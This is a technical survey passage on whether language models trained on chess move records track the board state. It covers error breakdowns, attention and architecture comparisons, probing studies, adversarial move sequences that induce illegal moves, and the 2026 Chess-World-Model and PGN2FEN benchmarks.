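Toshniwal and colleagues sorted the illegal end squares by the first thing wrong with them. A very few were squares that no piece could have reached from the start square. Others did not fit the kind of piece that stood there, as when a model moved a queen like a knight. In some cases the move fit the piece but another piece blocked its path, such as a pawn on c6 when the model moved a bishop from e4 to b7. The rest left the player's own king in check. The counts below are per 1,000 prompts for the piece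 moved next and leave out the unreachable squares.

| Training games | Version | Wrong kind of piece | Path blocked | King left in check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | Two-square | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 15,000 | RAP | 20 | 58 | 38 |
| 15,000 | AP | 1 | 99 | 29 |
| 50,000 | Two-square | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 50,000 | RAP | 3 | 30 | 18 |
| 50,000 | AP | 0 | 36 | 17 |
| 200,000 | Two-square | 1 | 10 | 12 |
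| 200,000 | RAP | 0 | 19 | 11 |
| 200,000 | AP | 0 | 13 | 5 |

The AP figures for the wrong kind of piece provide almost no evidence about tracking, because an AP prompt for the bishop on f1 ends in "B f1", and the model can get the kind of piece from the prompt without using the rest of the game. The RAP figures are more informative because a RAP prompt ends in "f1" alone, after a record with no letters. The errors still fell from 168 to 20.

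More data also cut these errors in the two-square model, from 168 to 16 and then to 1. The model may have misidentified pieces more often than these counts show, because a model that mistakes a queen for a rook will still choose a square the queen can reach, and about a fifth of the prompts concerned queens.

Errors involving blocked paths and exposed kings declined more slowly. Toshniwal and colleagues point out that to avoid them, the model has to work out the locations of several pieces from the record. It may have to check half a dozen squares for a bishop's move across the board.

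Piece letters should make little difference to blocked-path errors. Checking whether a path is clear requires knowing which squares are occupied and, at the end of the path, by which colour. Two-square notation already gives both through last-write lookups, apart from special cases such as castling. In the experiment, AP models mostly did no better than two-square models on blocked paths, and on the smallest training set they did worse. Part of this comes from how the errors were sorted, since an answer that fits the wrong kind of piece never counts as blocked. The one clear exception was on the largest set, where AP halved these errors from 26 to 13 when the question was about another piece.

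Whether a king is in check depends on what the enemy pieces are. When the models trained on 200,000 games moved a piece other than the king, they left the king in check 49 times with two-square notation, 36 times with RAP and 31 times with AP. Most of that drop came between two-square notation and RAP, so better training seems to have mattered more than easier records.

These errors also explain why models did worse on pieces that the player had not chosen. The two-square model trained on the largest set rarely mistook the kind of piece, with 1 such error when prompted with the piece moved next and 4 when prompted with another piece. But moves that left the king in check rose from 12 to 49, and moves through a blocked path rose from 10 to 26. Kings made up 13 per cent of the first set of prompts and 32 per cent of the second, and king moves are especially likely to end in check. Some of the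 pieces that the player had not chosen also had only pointless moves available, which a model trained on real games would seldom have seen.

### Why these games are a mild test

Two-square notation is hard in theory because the model has to identify the pieces, yet it learned to do so almost perfectly. The records did not require much depth, because no piece can have moved more than 50 times after 100 plies. By the formula Sanford and colleagues proved for hops through a string of letters, seven layers are enough for 50 hops, and the model had twelve.

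Most pieces in a real game have moved far fewer times than that, and the shape of a move often shows which piece made it. A piece's square is also a clue, since late in a game the piece on g1 is quite likely to be a castled king. A model can combine such clues without tracing anything, so its high accuracy does not show that it has learned a method that would work on the shuffled rook and queens. Toshniwal and colleagues tested only games between real players, and no record was longer than 100 plies.

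After training on 200,000 games, a model with 16 layers instead of 12, and otherwise the same dimensions, raised accuracy on pieces other than the one moved next from 91.9 to 94.7 per cent, but made no difference for the piece moved next. A wider model with 24 layers scored 94.6 per cent on other pieces and 98.2 per cent on the piece moved next. With only 15,000 training games, the larger models did worse than the 12-layer one, probably because they memorised the games.

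Finding one legal square is also easier than answering every legality query correctly, because a model can produce a legal move without recognising all the illegal ones. Toshniwal and colleagues therefore looked at more of the model's top-ranked answers, using a measure called R-precision. If a piece has five legal end squares, R-precision is the share of the model's first five answers that are legal. The two-square model trained on the largest set averaged 85.6 per cent for the piece moved next. R-precision is still an imperfect test of legality, because the model learned to predict what people play and can rank a legal blunder very low.

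### Shorter attention and other architectures

A transformer has no summary of the position, such as a FEN line, unless it builds one from the record. Toshniwal and colleagues checked how much the model relied on the whole record by limiting its attention to the last 50 tokens, or 25 plies. They also trained an LSTM, the recurrent network that had made no errors on the flip-flop task, and two transformers that approximate attention to save computation. The Reformer compares only tokens hashed into the same group, and the Performer estimates the attention weights with random features. The table gives the percentage of predicted end squares that were legal for the piece moved next.

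| Model | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with full attention | 74.0 | 92.9 | 97.7 |
| Transformer limited to 50 tokens | 69.5 | 86.0 | Uncertain |
| Reformer | 71.0 | 86.4 | 88.0 |
| Performer | 65.4 | 89.2 | 95.8 |
| LSTM | 60.2 | 73.8 | 93.4 |

The limit lowered the transformer's score by nearly seven points on the medium set. Its effect on the largest set is unclear because the paper prints the same five figures for the limited transformer and the Performer. The separate error counts match those figures for the Performer, so the limited transformer's row is probably a copying mistake. Toshniwal's doctoral thesis, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), includes the same experiment and repeats both rows.

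The limited model did well even though the test records were two to four times as long as its window. A limit like this normally applies within each layer, so information can travel 50 tokens in one layer and another 50 in the next, and twelve layers are enough to relay it across the whole record. But the model can no longer fetch an old entry in a single step, as a last-write lookup must for a piece that has not moved for forty plies.

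The Performer's errors fit this explanation. After training on 50,000 games, it made 41 errors about the type of piece, compared with 16 for the full-attention model, but slightly fewer errors involving blocked paths. Identifying a piece requires finding particular entries in a long record, and approximate attention may be too imprecise to do that reliably.

The LSTM's low scores are harder to reconcile with the theory, which favours recurrent networks for tracking. With 200,000 games the LSTM did about as well as the transformer with 50,000, and it was still improving quickly, so it probably scored low for lack of data. It also had less than 40 per cent as many parameters as the transformer. The result does not show that recurrent networks are bad at following chess games. In the benchmark Walker and Lyons published in 2026, later recurrent models beat transformers.

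### Looking inside the models

In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar (2024) found that the original twelve-layer model could regularly play thirty complete moves before suggesting an illegal one. They also averaged the attention patterns of its 144 heads over the first ten plies of 1,000 games. Twenty of the heads attended to the earlier moves of one player, either the one about to move or the opponent. Others concentrated on earlier start squares or earlier end squares. Some of these heads attended to every previous move, which is consistent with the harm done by a short window.

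These patterns would help a model track which player owns each piece. They do not show how the model identifies a piece, because the entry that identifies it differs from game to game, and averaging over 1,000 games obscures any lookup of that entry.

*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) reports on another twelve-layer transformer, trained on two-square records of 94 million online games, 470 times as many as the largest set in the original study. Its suggested moves were legal 99.9 per cent of the time. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 97.7 per cent, because the newer evaluation covered whole games, including their easy openings.

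The same study tested whether the model uses a representation of the board. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the piece on each square from the model's internal state. They then altered that state to erase one piece, and checked whether the model's next move would be legal on a board without it. The model gave 89 per cent of its probability to moves that were legal on the altered board, compared with 41 per cent when the researchers left its state alone. So the model uses something like a board when it chooses a move. But the researchers made these edits within the first 18 plies, when few pieces have moved more than once or twice.

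Most of the remaining illegal moves came immediately after a pawn promoted. Only about one token in a thousand marks a promotion, so even 94 million games gave the model relatively few examples to train on.

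## Models trained on standard notation, and games built to make models fail

Standard notation leaves out most origin squares, but small transformers can still learn to play legal moves from it. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two models on about 16 million Lichess games, which they read one character at a time. One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million parameters. The smaller model played legal moves 99.6 per cent of the time and the larger one 99.8 per cent. In a sample of 100 games, all had diverged from the training data by the tenth turn, so the models were not reproducing memorised games. A simple classifier could read the contents of 99.6 per cent of squares from the larger model's internal state.

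Malmborg and Östlund (2025), in *Chessformer*, repeated the experiment with models of the same two depths but made each move a single token. In 10,000 positions outside the training data, the 16-layer model's first choice was legal 99.2 per cent of the time. The figure for the 8-layer model was 98.7 per cent, according to *Chess-GPT*, a note by their supervisor, Amaury Gouverneur.

### How long a model lasts at 99.8 per cent

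If a share p of a model's moves are legal and its errors are independent, the chance of n legal moves in a row is p^n.

| Share of moves that are legal | 50 legal moves in a row | 100 in a row | 200 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.6% | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| 99.8% | 90% | 82% | 67% |

A model playing against an opponent makes half the moves, so 100 of its own moves take 200 plies. That exceeds the input limit of Karvonen's models, which was 1,023 characters, or about 184 plies. Karvonen stopped games against the chess engine Stockfish after 90 turns.

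The errors are unlikely to be independent, because some positions are much harder than others. Suppose a model makes no illegal moves in nine games out of ten, but 2 per cent of its moves in the tenth are illegal. Its average error rate is still 0.2 per cent, but about 91 per cent of its 100-move games contain no illegal move, compared with 82 per cent if the errors were independent. But if errors become more common as the record grows, an average taken mostly over short records understates the error rate in long games.

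Errors are more common in some situations, including when the king is in check. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model, Allie, on 91 million human games in two-square notation. Its top-ranked move was legal 100.0 per cent of the time in human games and 99.9 per cent of the time in games of random legal moves. When its king was in check in a random game, the figure fell to 96.6 per cent, which makes the error rate more than twenty times as high as in random games overall.

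How often a model makes illegal moves also depends on its opponent. *chessLLM*, the documentation of a hobbyist's 94-million-parameter model trained on standard notation, reports that 99.22 per cent of moves were legal when the model played both sides. Against Stockfish, the model lost 24 of 60 games by making an illegal move. At its self-play error rate, it would fail that often only if it made about 65 moves per game, and few games last that long. Its developer suggests that Stockfish quickly steers the game into positions unlike those in the training data.

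In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) measured how failures build up over a game. Their training games lasted at most 150 plies, and many of their models became extremely unreliable immediately after that point. This sudden failure is a different problem from gradually losing track of the pieces. When they repeated the experiment with LLaMA, a second transformer design that encodes positions in the text differently, some of those models could still play legal moves beyond ply 150.

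### Playing a legal move and judging one

A model that chooses its own moves can avoid hard questions about legality. In the game with a rook and four queens described earlier, Black can always move the king between h7 and h8. A model playing Black could do this forever without making an illegal move or identifying which piece is the rook. It would have to identify the rook to judge whether a8b7 is legal.

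Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if the move it chooses is legal after every legal record that allows another move, so a single illegal choice after such a record proves that a model is not sound. A sound model may still be unable to tell whether a given move is legal, since it only has to find one legal move. Balogh and Jelasity cite theoretical results showing that, under reasonable assumptions, a learner can become sound from examples alone, but that no learner can always work out the complete set of valid continuations.

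A move predictor can be used to judge legality by counting a move as legal if the model gives it at least 1 per cent probability. This works badly for a model trained on human games, which may give a legal blunder a lower probability than that. Balogh and Jelasity compared the moves above this threshold with the legal moves and found a closer match for models trained on random games than for those trained on real ones. Training a model to give every legal move equal probability also improved the match.

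### An opponent that looks for mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 twelve-layer models on two-square records, using six sets of games and four training methods. Three sets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games of random legal play. The other three contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games between Stockfish and engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess. The models learned either to predict the next token or to spread probability equally over the legal options, and half also learned to report the board. On unseen games of the same kind, the models trained on the largest random set, the Stockfish games or the Lichess games played legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time.

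In each test, a program played White, using only legal moves, and the model replied as Black with its top-ranked move. In the strongest attack, the program tried every legal move and chose the one that led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. The attack succeeded if the model made an illegal move or announced the end of a game that was not over. Each model played from 1,000 different ten-ply openings taken from its own training data.

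None of the models was sound. The attack made the next-token model trained on 10 million random games fail in 97 per cent of games, and the corresponding Lichess model fail in between 38 and 39 per cent. On ordinary test games, however, 99.85 per cent of the Lichess model's moves were legal. If its errors were independent and occurred at that rate, it would make an illegal move in only about 10 per cent of games in which it made 70 moves.

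The Lichess model did much worse when the game began with random legal moves. The table gives the percentage of games in which it failed.

| How White chose its moves after the opening | Ten plies from training games | 20 random plies | 40 random plies | 60 random plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly | 10.7 | 24.4 | 36.0 | 49.5 |
| The model's own top-ranked legal move | 28.7 | 20.3 | 24.4 | 35.1 |
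| Strongest attack | 38–39 | 66.7 | 78.5 | 86.4 |

After 60 random plies, the model failed in about half its games, even though White chose moves at random rather than to exploit its weaknesses. It failed in only 11 per cent of games against the same kind of opponent when they began from a familiar opening. Those games lasted just 50 plies on average after the opening, presumably because the model soon checkmated its random opponent. Part of its apparent reliability may therefore come from winning before it had time to make a mistake.

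A Lichess model trained to spread probability equally over the legal options failed in 91 per cent of such games, although 99.98 per cent of its moves on the test set were legal. It had not learned to prefer good moves, so its games were long, averaging 132 plies after the opening, which is close to the length at which many of these models failed.

### What the mistakes were

Some of the failures were premature endings rather than illegal moves. When White played the next-token Lichess model's own preferred moves from familiar openings, the model wrongly signalled the end of the game in 21.2 per cent of games and made an illegal move in 3.0 per cent. About 70 per cent of its training games had ended early, usually because a player resigned, and the model seems to have learned to stop early too. Stopping early breaks the rules of the test but is weak evidence of whether the model had tracked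 the pieces correctly. In most of the other tests, illegal moves were the main cause of failure.

Balogh and Jelasity sorted the illegal moves by type. Only two types, moving from an empty square and moving one of the opponent's pieces, clearly show that a model had the wrong board position. The most common errors could come from either a misplaced piece or a rule the model had not fully learned. Models often chose a piece that could not move at all, perhaps because other pieces blocked it or because it could not stop a check. They also jumped over pieces, castled illegally or put their king next to the enemy king. The strongest attack produced a larger share of these ambiguous errors than the other attacks did.

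The illegal moves in *chessLLM*'s self-play test point more towards errors in tracking pieces. Of 87 illegal moves, 80 were correctly written in standard notation but impossible in the position, usually because the piece could not reach the named square. But that kind of error can come from a mistake about the piece's own square or about another piece blocking its path.

### Lost pieces or unfamiliar positions

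Random openings make tracking harder because they remove many of the clues in ordinary games, such as the likelihood that a piece on g1 is a castled king. A model that relied on such clues would lose track of the pieces. But random openings also lead to positions unlike any in human games, where a model might apply the rules badly even if it tracked every piece correctly.

Unfamiliar positions can cause illegal moves without any tracking. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, gave a 270-million-parameter model the current position as a FEN line. They had removed from its training data every position with more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, or with two bishops of one player on the same colour. In tests of about 1,000 positions each, the model's moves were legal in the following shares of cases:

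| Kind of position | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles and ordinary game positions | 100% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5–97.0% |
| White with 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights against a lone king | 90.2% |

All four illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles involved pinned pieces. An error rate of 3 per cent per move would lead to an illegal move in most 40-move games, so unfamiliarity alone could in principle produce failure rates like those in the adversarial study. But a board after 20 random plies is usually much less strange than one with fifteen knights, so the comparison does not show how much unfamiliarity contributed to the Lichess model's failures.

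A model can also lack practice with a particular rule. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained a chess model on complete games but never trained it to predict the replies to check. When its king was in check, the model gave 48 per cent of its probability to moves that would have been legal if it were not in check, compared with 2 per cent for a model with normal training. In positions with at least two legal replies, the legal reply it ranked highest was still the move the player had chosen 64 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent for the normally trained model. This suggests that it was following the game well but had not learned to respond to check. Marosi and Antal then restored the missing training. With less than 1 per cent of the data needed to learn the skill from scratch, the model moved a third of its probability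 away from the moves that ignored check.

A random opening can also weaken a model's play. Karvonen's 16-layer model scored 69.6 per cent against Stockfish's lowest level in normal games but 16.7 per cent after 20 random moves. A classifier trained to read the players' skill from the model's internal state labelled 99.4 per cent of the games with random openings as low-skill. Karvonen raised the score to 43.2 per cent by shifting that state towards stronger play. The model had apparently been imitating weak players because the opening resembled their play, so much of the drop did not come from losing track of the position. These scores measure playing strength, however, not whether the moves were legal.

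The adversarial study also has evidence that a model's internal state often still contains the position when the model makes an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity ran an attack designed to confuse a classifier that read the board from this internal state. For the next-token models trained on the three largest sets, only 14 to 19 per cent of the illegal moves were legal on the board the classifier reported. When the model had also learned to report the board, the share fell to between 2 and 5 per cent. In most cases, the reported board was accurate enough to rule out the move. This weakens the case that the models had lost track of the position, but a classifier may extract information that the model does not use to choose its move. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that most of their models made little use of this information, although the editing experiment in the previous section found that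 a similar model did use something like a board.

Unfamiliarity is a less convincing explanation for models trained on random games. In their training data, every legal move was equally likely, so an attacker's odd moves were no less likely than sensible ones. Yet the strongest attack made the next-token model trained on 10 million random games play an illegal move in 44.5 per cent of games. The attack may have reached rare kinds of position, or positions where the model had misplaced a piece.

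A test could separate the two causes by keeping the position the same and changing only the record. Researchers could reach one ordinary position by a short route and by a long one with many detours, such as knights going out and back, and ask the same legality queries after each. Any extra errors after the long route would then come from reading the record. The model would need training on games with detours, so that the long record was not unfamiliar. To measure the effect of strange positions, researchers could also train the same model to read FEN lines and compare its answers with and without the game record. Half the queries should concern illegal moves, so that a model that always answered "legal" would get only half of them right.

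Marosi and Antal have already used part of this design, pairing positions so that the legal move on each board was illegal on the other. Normally trained models ranked the legal move higher on both boards in 93 to 97 per cent of pairs. A model that ranked the two moves the same way on every board would have scored zero. The records of the two rook games in the section on standard notation differ in a single entry, so the games would make a similar pair for testing long records.

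## The 2026 Chess-World-Model benchmark: exact positions over hundreds of plies

Illegal moves are ambiguous evidence about tracking, so Walker and Lyons designed their benchmark, Chess-World-Model, to test it directly. Without having to choose or judge moves, models read a game in two-square notation, one token per ply, and output the whole position after every ply.

### Seventy-five labels after every ply

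Each report has 75 labels. Sixty-four give the contents of the squares, with thirteen options for each. Seven are rule flags for the side to move, the four castling rights, and the file and rank of any en passant square. The last four hold the two FEN counters, which give the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move and the current full-move number. Each counter takes two bytes, and a model picks each byte from 256 options.

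Exact-state accuracy counts a position as correct only if all 75 labels are right. On human games, the smallest transformer got 95.8 per cent of individual labels right, missing about three per position on average. It got all 75 right in only 26.7 per cent of positions.

The training data came from nearly 10 million games played on Lichess in March 2025, with 680 million positions. During training the models received the correct labels after every ply, whereas the models of Toshniwal and colleagues had only the text of the games to learn from. Walker and Lyons then tested their models on three kinds of game:

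- 10,000 human games from April 2025, which average about 69 plies
- 10,000 games of random legal play, which average about 328 plies
- random legal play cut to the lengths of human games

Random games last so long because neither side is trying to win. Every move in them, identified by its start and end squares, also occurs in the human games used for training, but the moves come in unfamiliar orders and lead to unfamiliar positions.

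### One transformer and three recurrent designs

The transformer is a standard one, similar to LLaMA. The other three designs are recurrent:

- SLiCE, from *Structured Linear CDEs*, multiplies its state by a block-diagonal matrix, which mixes the numbers within small groups (of eight, in this benchmark) but not between groups.
- Mamba-3, which Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, presented as a successor to Mamba-2, can rotate pairs of numbers in its state by an angle that depends on the input, where Mamba-2 could only shrink them.
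- Gated DeltaNet, from *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), stores values under keys, and can overwrite the value under one key or let the whole memory fade.

Walker and Lyons built each design in four sizes, from one layer with about 3 million parameters to six layers with 35 to 41 million. They ran 1,728 short training runs to find good settings, then trained the best version of each design and size on the full data four times. The table gives exact-state accuracy in per cent for the smallest and largest models.

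| Model | Human games, smallest | Human games, largest | Random at human lengths, smallest | Random at human lengths, largest | Full-length random, smallest | Full-length random, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 26.7 | 99.96 | 12.4 | 97.4 | 2.6 | 72.9 |
| SLiCE | 41.2 | 99.95 | 19.4 | 96.6 | 4.1 | 73.5 |
| Mamba-3 | 52.0 | 99.99 | 26.5 | 99.0 | 5.7 | 81.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 49.5 | 99.96 | 23.7 | 98.7 | 5.1 | 61.2 |

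The largest models made almost no errors on human games, and memorised openings do not explain this. At 17 per cent of the points in the human test games, the moves so far exactly matched the start of a training game. When Walker and Lyons excluded those points, all four models still scored between 99.93 and 99.98 per cent.

The recurrent designs had their clearest advantage at small sizes. With two layers, the transformer scored 74.4 per cent on human games, while the recurrent designs scored 96.6 to 99.1 per cent. The gap was wider on random play of human length, where the transformer scored 39.1 per cent and the others 74.7 to 88.4 per cent. With six layers, the transformer outscored SLiCE on random play of human length and Gated DeltaNet on full-length random play. Only Mamba-3 beat the transformer on every test at every size.

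The transformer's rapid improvement is roughly what we would expect if it needed depth to trace pieces. Sanford and colleagues proved a formula for hops through a string of letters, by which two layers are enough for one hop, four for seven and six for 31. But the larger models were also wider and had more parameters, so the benchmark does not show how much of the gain came from depth.

### Strange play and long games

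Random games cut to human lengths separate the effect of unfamiliar play from the effect of game length. The largest transformer got 0.04 per cent of positions wrong in human games, 2.6 per cent in random games of the same length, and 27 per cent in full-length random games. Unfamiliar play therefore caused many errors even in short games, and the error rate was about ten times as high in full-length ones.

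The errors were concentrated in a minority of games. The transformer got every position right in 76.6 per cent of the random games of human length. If it had made errors independently at 2.6 per cent of positions, it would have had only a 16 per cent chance of getting a whole 69-ply game right. Errors would cluster this way if a model that misidentifies a rook as a queen repeats the error until the piece leaves the board.

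In full-length games, accuracy fell steeply as the number of plies increased. The next table shows the largest models' results in full-length random play. The last column gives the share of the transformer's individual labels that were correct.

| Plies | Full-move number | Transformer, exact | Mamba-3, exact | SLiCE, exact | Gated DeltaNet, exact | Transformer, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
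| 0–20 | 1–10 | 99.99% | 100.0% | 99.98% | 99.98% | 100.0% |
| 80–100 | 41–50 | 89.8% | 96.0% | 86.5% | 95.1% | 99.9% |
| 160–180 | 81–90 | 80.0% | 89.0% | 80.2% | 86.8% | 99.7% |
| 240–260 | 121–130 | 72.8% | 88.3% | 82.0% | 13.2% | 99.6% |
| 320–340 | 161–170 | 37.6% | 46.4% | 34.5% | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| 400–420 | 201–210 | 0.04% | 20.7% | 14.3% | 0% | 96.0% |
| 500–520 | 251–260 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93.5% |

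At plies 400 to 420, the transformer got almost none of the positions entirely right, but on average only three of the 75 labels in each were wrong. It had therefore not completely lost track of the position, even that late in the game.

### Counters that training games rarely reach

Much of the late collapse probably comes from the full-move number, which is 201 at ply 400. Few human games pass even move 100. These models treat the 256 values of a byte as unrelated options, so a model learns to choose 201 only from training games in which 201 was the right answer. At ply 510 the number reaches 256, which doesn't fit in one byte, so the other byte also has to change from 0 to 1. No model got any position right between plies 500 and 520.

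Gated DeltaNet's sudden drop looks like the same problem. Between plies 240 and 260, only 13 per cent of its positions were exact, but it averaged about one wrong label per position. A model that placed every piece correctly but could not produce the right move number would score similarly.

Walker and Lyons also scored each part of the position separately, averaging over all full-length random play. The figures below are again for the largest models.

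| Model | All 64 squares right | All rule flags right | Squares and flags right | Both counters right | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 81.3% | 97.5% | 81.1% | 84.9% | 72.9% |
| SLiCE | 85.0% | 98.3% | 84.6% | 84.8% | 73.5% |
| Mamba-3 | 92.1% | 99.3% | 92.0% | 87.0% | 81.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 87.4% | 99.9% | 87.4% | 65.9% | 61.2% |

If the counters are ignored, Gated DeltaNet moves from last place to second, and the transformer drops to last. This ranking is better for judging legality because, apart from draws, the counters don't affect whether a move is legal.

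The counters explain only some of the transformer's errors. In 8 per cent of positions it got only the counters wrong, but in another 19 per cent it got a square or rule flag wrong. Errors also began well before the move numbers became unusual. Between plies 80 and 100, when the full-move number is in the forties, about 10 per cent of the transformer's positions were wrong, mostly by a single label. Mistaking one piece for another, such as a rook for a queen, would produce a single wrong label, but so would miscounting the plies since the last pawn move or capture. The published label averages do not distinguish the two.

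Walker and Lyons give the split between squares, flags and counters only for whole games, not ply by ply, so their results don't show how quickly the models lose track of the pieces after ply 300. Between plies 500 and 520, the transformer averaged 4.9 wrong labels per position. Only four labels are counters, so on average at least 0.9 of the errors must have been in the squares or rule flags. That is a substantial number if few pieces are left, as is likely after 500 random plies. A high share of correct labels means less at that stage, because a model can get most of the squares right by calling them empty. The three recurrent models averaged between 2.1 and 2.9 wrong labels, so all of their errors could have been in the counters.

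SLiCE's accuracy even rose slightly between plies 160 and 260, possibly because captures make the task easier. They remove pieces that a model would otherwise have to identify, including any it has already misidentified.

The length of the record may also have caused some of the transformer's errors on squares. The model learned from games of human length, so it had seldom had to attend to 300 entries. Many of the models that Balogh and Jelasity trained became unreliable as soon as a game passed the maximum length in their training data. Training on longer games might fix such errors without making the model deeper.

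### Do richer state updates help?

Two-square notation gives the start and end squares of each ply but doesn't name the piece. A recurrent model that stores each square's contents in a separate part of its state therefore has to move whatever is stored for the start square to the part for the end square. It can do this in one step with a suitable non-diagonal transition matrix, but not with a diagonal one.

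DeltaNet, the design that Gated DeltaNet extends, multiplies its state by a matrix of this form:

`A = I − β k kᵀ`

Here I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and the model computes the number β and the vector k, which has length 1, from the input. Suppose the state has two places and k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 2, the matrix swaps their contents, just as an ordinary chess move swaps a piece with an empty square. For a capture, the model first has to erase the piece on the destination square, which it can do with β = 1 and a k whose only nonzero entry is at that place.

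A swap multiplies the difference between two values by −1, so its matrix has an eigenvalue of −1. The original DeltaNet kept β between 0 and 1, which rules out negative eigenvalues and therefore swaps. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proved that a finite-precision linear recurrent model with only positive eigenvalues cannot solve even the light-switch problem at every length. Repeated flips make its state settle or grow steadily instead of alternating. When they let β go up to 2, performance on state-tracking tasks improved.

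To test whether such differences matter in chess, Walker and Lyons also trained a weaker version of each recurrent design. They replaced SLiCE's blocks with a diagonal matrix, Mamba-3 with Mamba-2, and the full Gated DeltaNet with one restricted to positive eigenvalues. The table shows the stronger version's gain over the weaker one in exact-state accuracy, in percentage points, on random play of human length.

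| Layers | SLiCE: blocks over diagonal | Mamba-3 over Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet: negative eigenvalues allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +1.2 |
| 2 | +22.2 | +13.2 | +8.1 |
| 4 | +7.5 | +3.3 | +2.0 |
| 6 | +5.3 | +3.2 | −0.15 |

Eleven of the twelve comparisons favour the richer update. The weaker six-layer versions of SLiCE and Mamba scored 91.3 and 95.8 per cent, below the transformer's 97.4. Carrying a state forward is therefore not enough to beat attention, and the kind of update matters.

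Two of the three designs give less clear evidence than their large gains suggest. Diagonal SLiCE has fewer parameters than the block version and was sometimes numerically unstable on long random games. Size cannot fully explain the gap between them, because a four-layer block model beat the six-layer diagonal one by three points with about two-thirds as many parameters. Mamba-3 is nearly the same size as Mamba-2, but besides adding rotations, Lahoti and colleagues made its update combine the current input with the previous one, and the version in the benchmark does more computation per step.

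Gated DeltaNet provides the cleanest comparison, since its two versions have the same number of parameters and differ only in the permitted eigenvalues. It is also the one in which the benefit of negative eigenvalues disappears. On random play of human length, the six-layer model scored 98.9 per cent without them and 98.7 per cent with them. The confidence interval for the difference excludes zero, but it accounts only for variation in the choice of test games. Each final score comes from a single training run, and another run could easily shift it by more than 0.15 points.

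A deeper model may have other ways to move a piece, such as reading the old square in one layer and writing to the new one in the next. Scores near 99 per cent also leave little room for improvement. Full-length random play leaves more room, and the two versions tied there too, at 61.2 per cent each. But the counters lower both scores and could hide a difference in how well the models track the pieces. The ablations support the claim that richer updates help small models, but leave open whether negative eigenvalues help large ones.

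### Why Mamba-3's lead is not a sign of S5 tracking

The theory of permutation problems would not have predicted that Mamba-3 would win. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) studies models that multiply each number in their state by a complex number that depends on the input. This is equivalent to rotating and scaling pairs of real numbers, which is the core of Mamba-3's update. The paper proves that one layer can track a group only if the order of its operations never matters. More layers can track solvable groups, with each layer handling one level of nesting, but no number of layers is enough for S5. The proof assumes finite precision and, unlike the circuit argument, does not depend on a conjecture.

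In their experiments, multi-layer models of this kind often failed to learn groups they could in principle track. Lahoti and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They designed the rotations mainly for problems such as the light switch, which a model can solve with a half-turn for each flip.

DeltaNet is much more expressive in theory. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* that it can solve PNC1-complete problems. PNC1 contains NC1, and theorists consider it only slightly larger. *Structured Linear CDEs* reports that SLiCE solved the A5 permutation task with a single layer. Yet on random games of human length, the largest Mamba-3 ranked first and the largest SLiCE last.

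The benchmark's games are much less demanding than the S5 word problem, because random players hardly ever shuffle a rook among identical queens for a hundred plies. A model can do well on these games by learning quickly from the training data and storing information reliably, without being able to compose permutations from S5.

### Tests that remain to be run

All of the models read moves in two-square notation, so the benchmark cannot show how much naming the pieces would help. Adding the piece to each move token would be a small change. If the models' main difficulty is identifying pieces, this change should remove most errors on the squares without affecting errors in the full-move number.

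Walker and Lyons did not test S5-style shuffles either, although their trained models could take them as input without modification. The encoding described earlier can begin from the standard starting position, and the model's label for a8 would show whether it had tracked the rook. Comparing SLiCE with Mamba-3 on such games would test the theory much more directly than random play does. Walker and Lyons suggest testing adversarial sequences, longer games and positions involving rare rules.

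The benchmark also contains no legality queries, but its scores imply a minimum accuracy for answering them. Suppose a chess program applied the rules to the position a model reports. Leaving draws aside, all its answers would be right whenever the model had every square and rule flag right. In full-length random games, the largest transformer did so for 81 per cent of positions and the largest Mamba-3 model for 92 per cent. The share of correct answers would probably be higher, because an error such as mistaking a queen for a rook changes the answer to only some queries.

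## General language models asked to reconstruct a position from a game record

Anyone can ask a general language model for a position by pasting in the moves of a game. In May 2025 Aidan Cooper built a benchmark, PGN2FEN, around that request. PGN, or Portable Game Notation, is the usual file format for games and writes moves in standard notation. The model reads a PGN record and has to produce the FEN line for the final position. For the first nine plies of the sample game, the record and the correct answer are:

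`1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nf6 3. d4 exd4 4. e5 Ne4 5. Qxd4`

`rnbqkb1r/pppp1ppp/8/4P3/3Qn3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNB1KB1R b KQkq - 0 5`

Cooper's benchmark, PGN2FEN, mainly measures whether a model gets the whole FEN line right. According to *ChessQA*, it exposed failures over long games, both in recovering the position and in following the rules. Walker and Lyons trained their models on the correct position after every ply of millions of games, whereas PGN2FEN tests general models without further training.

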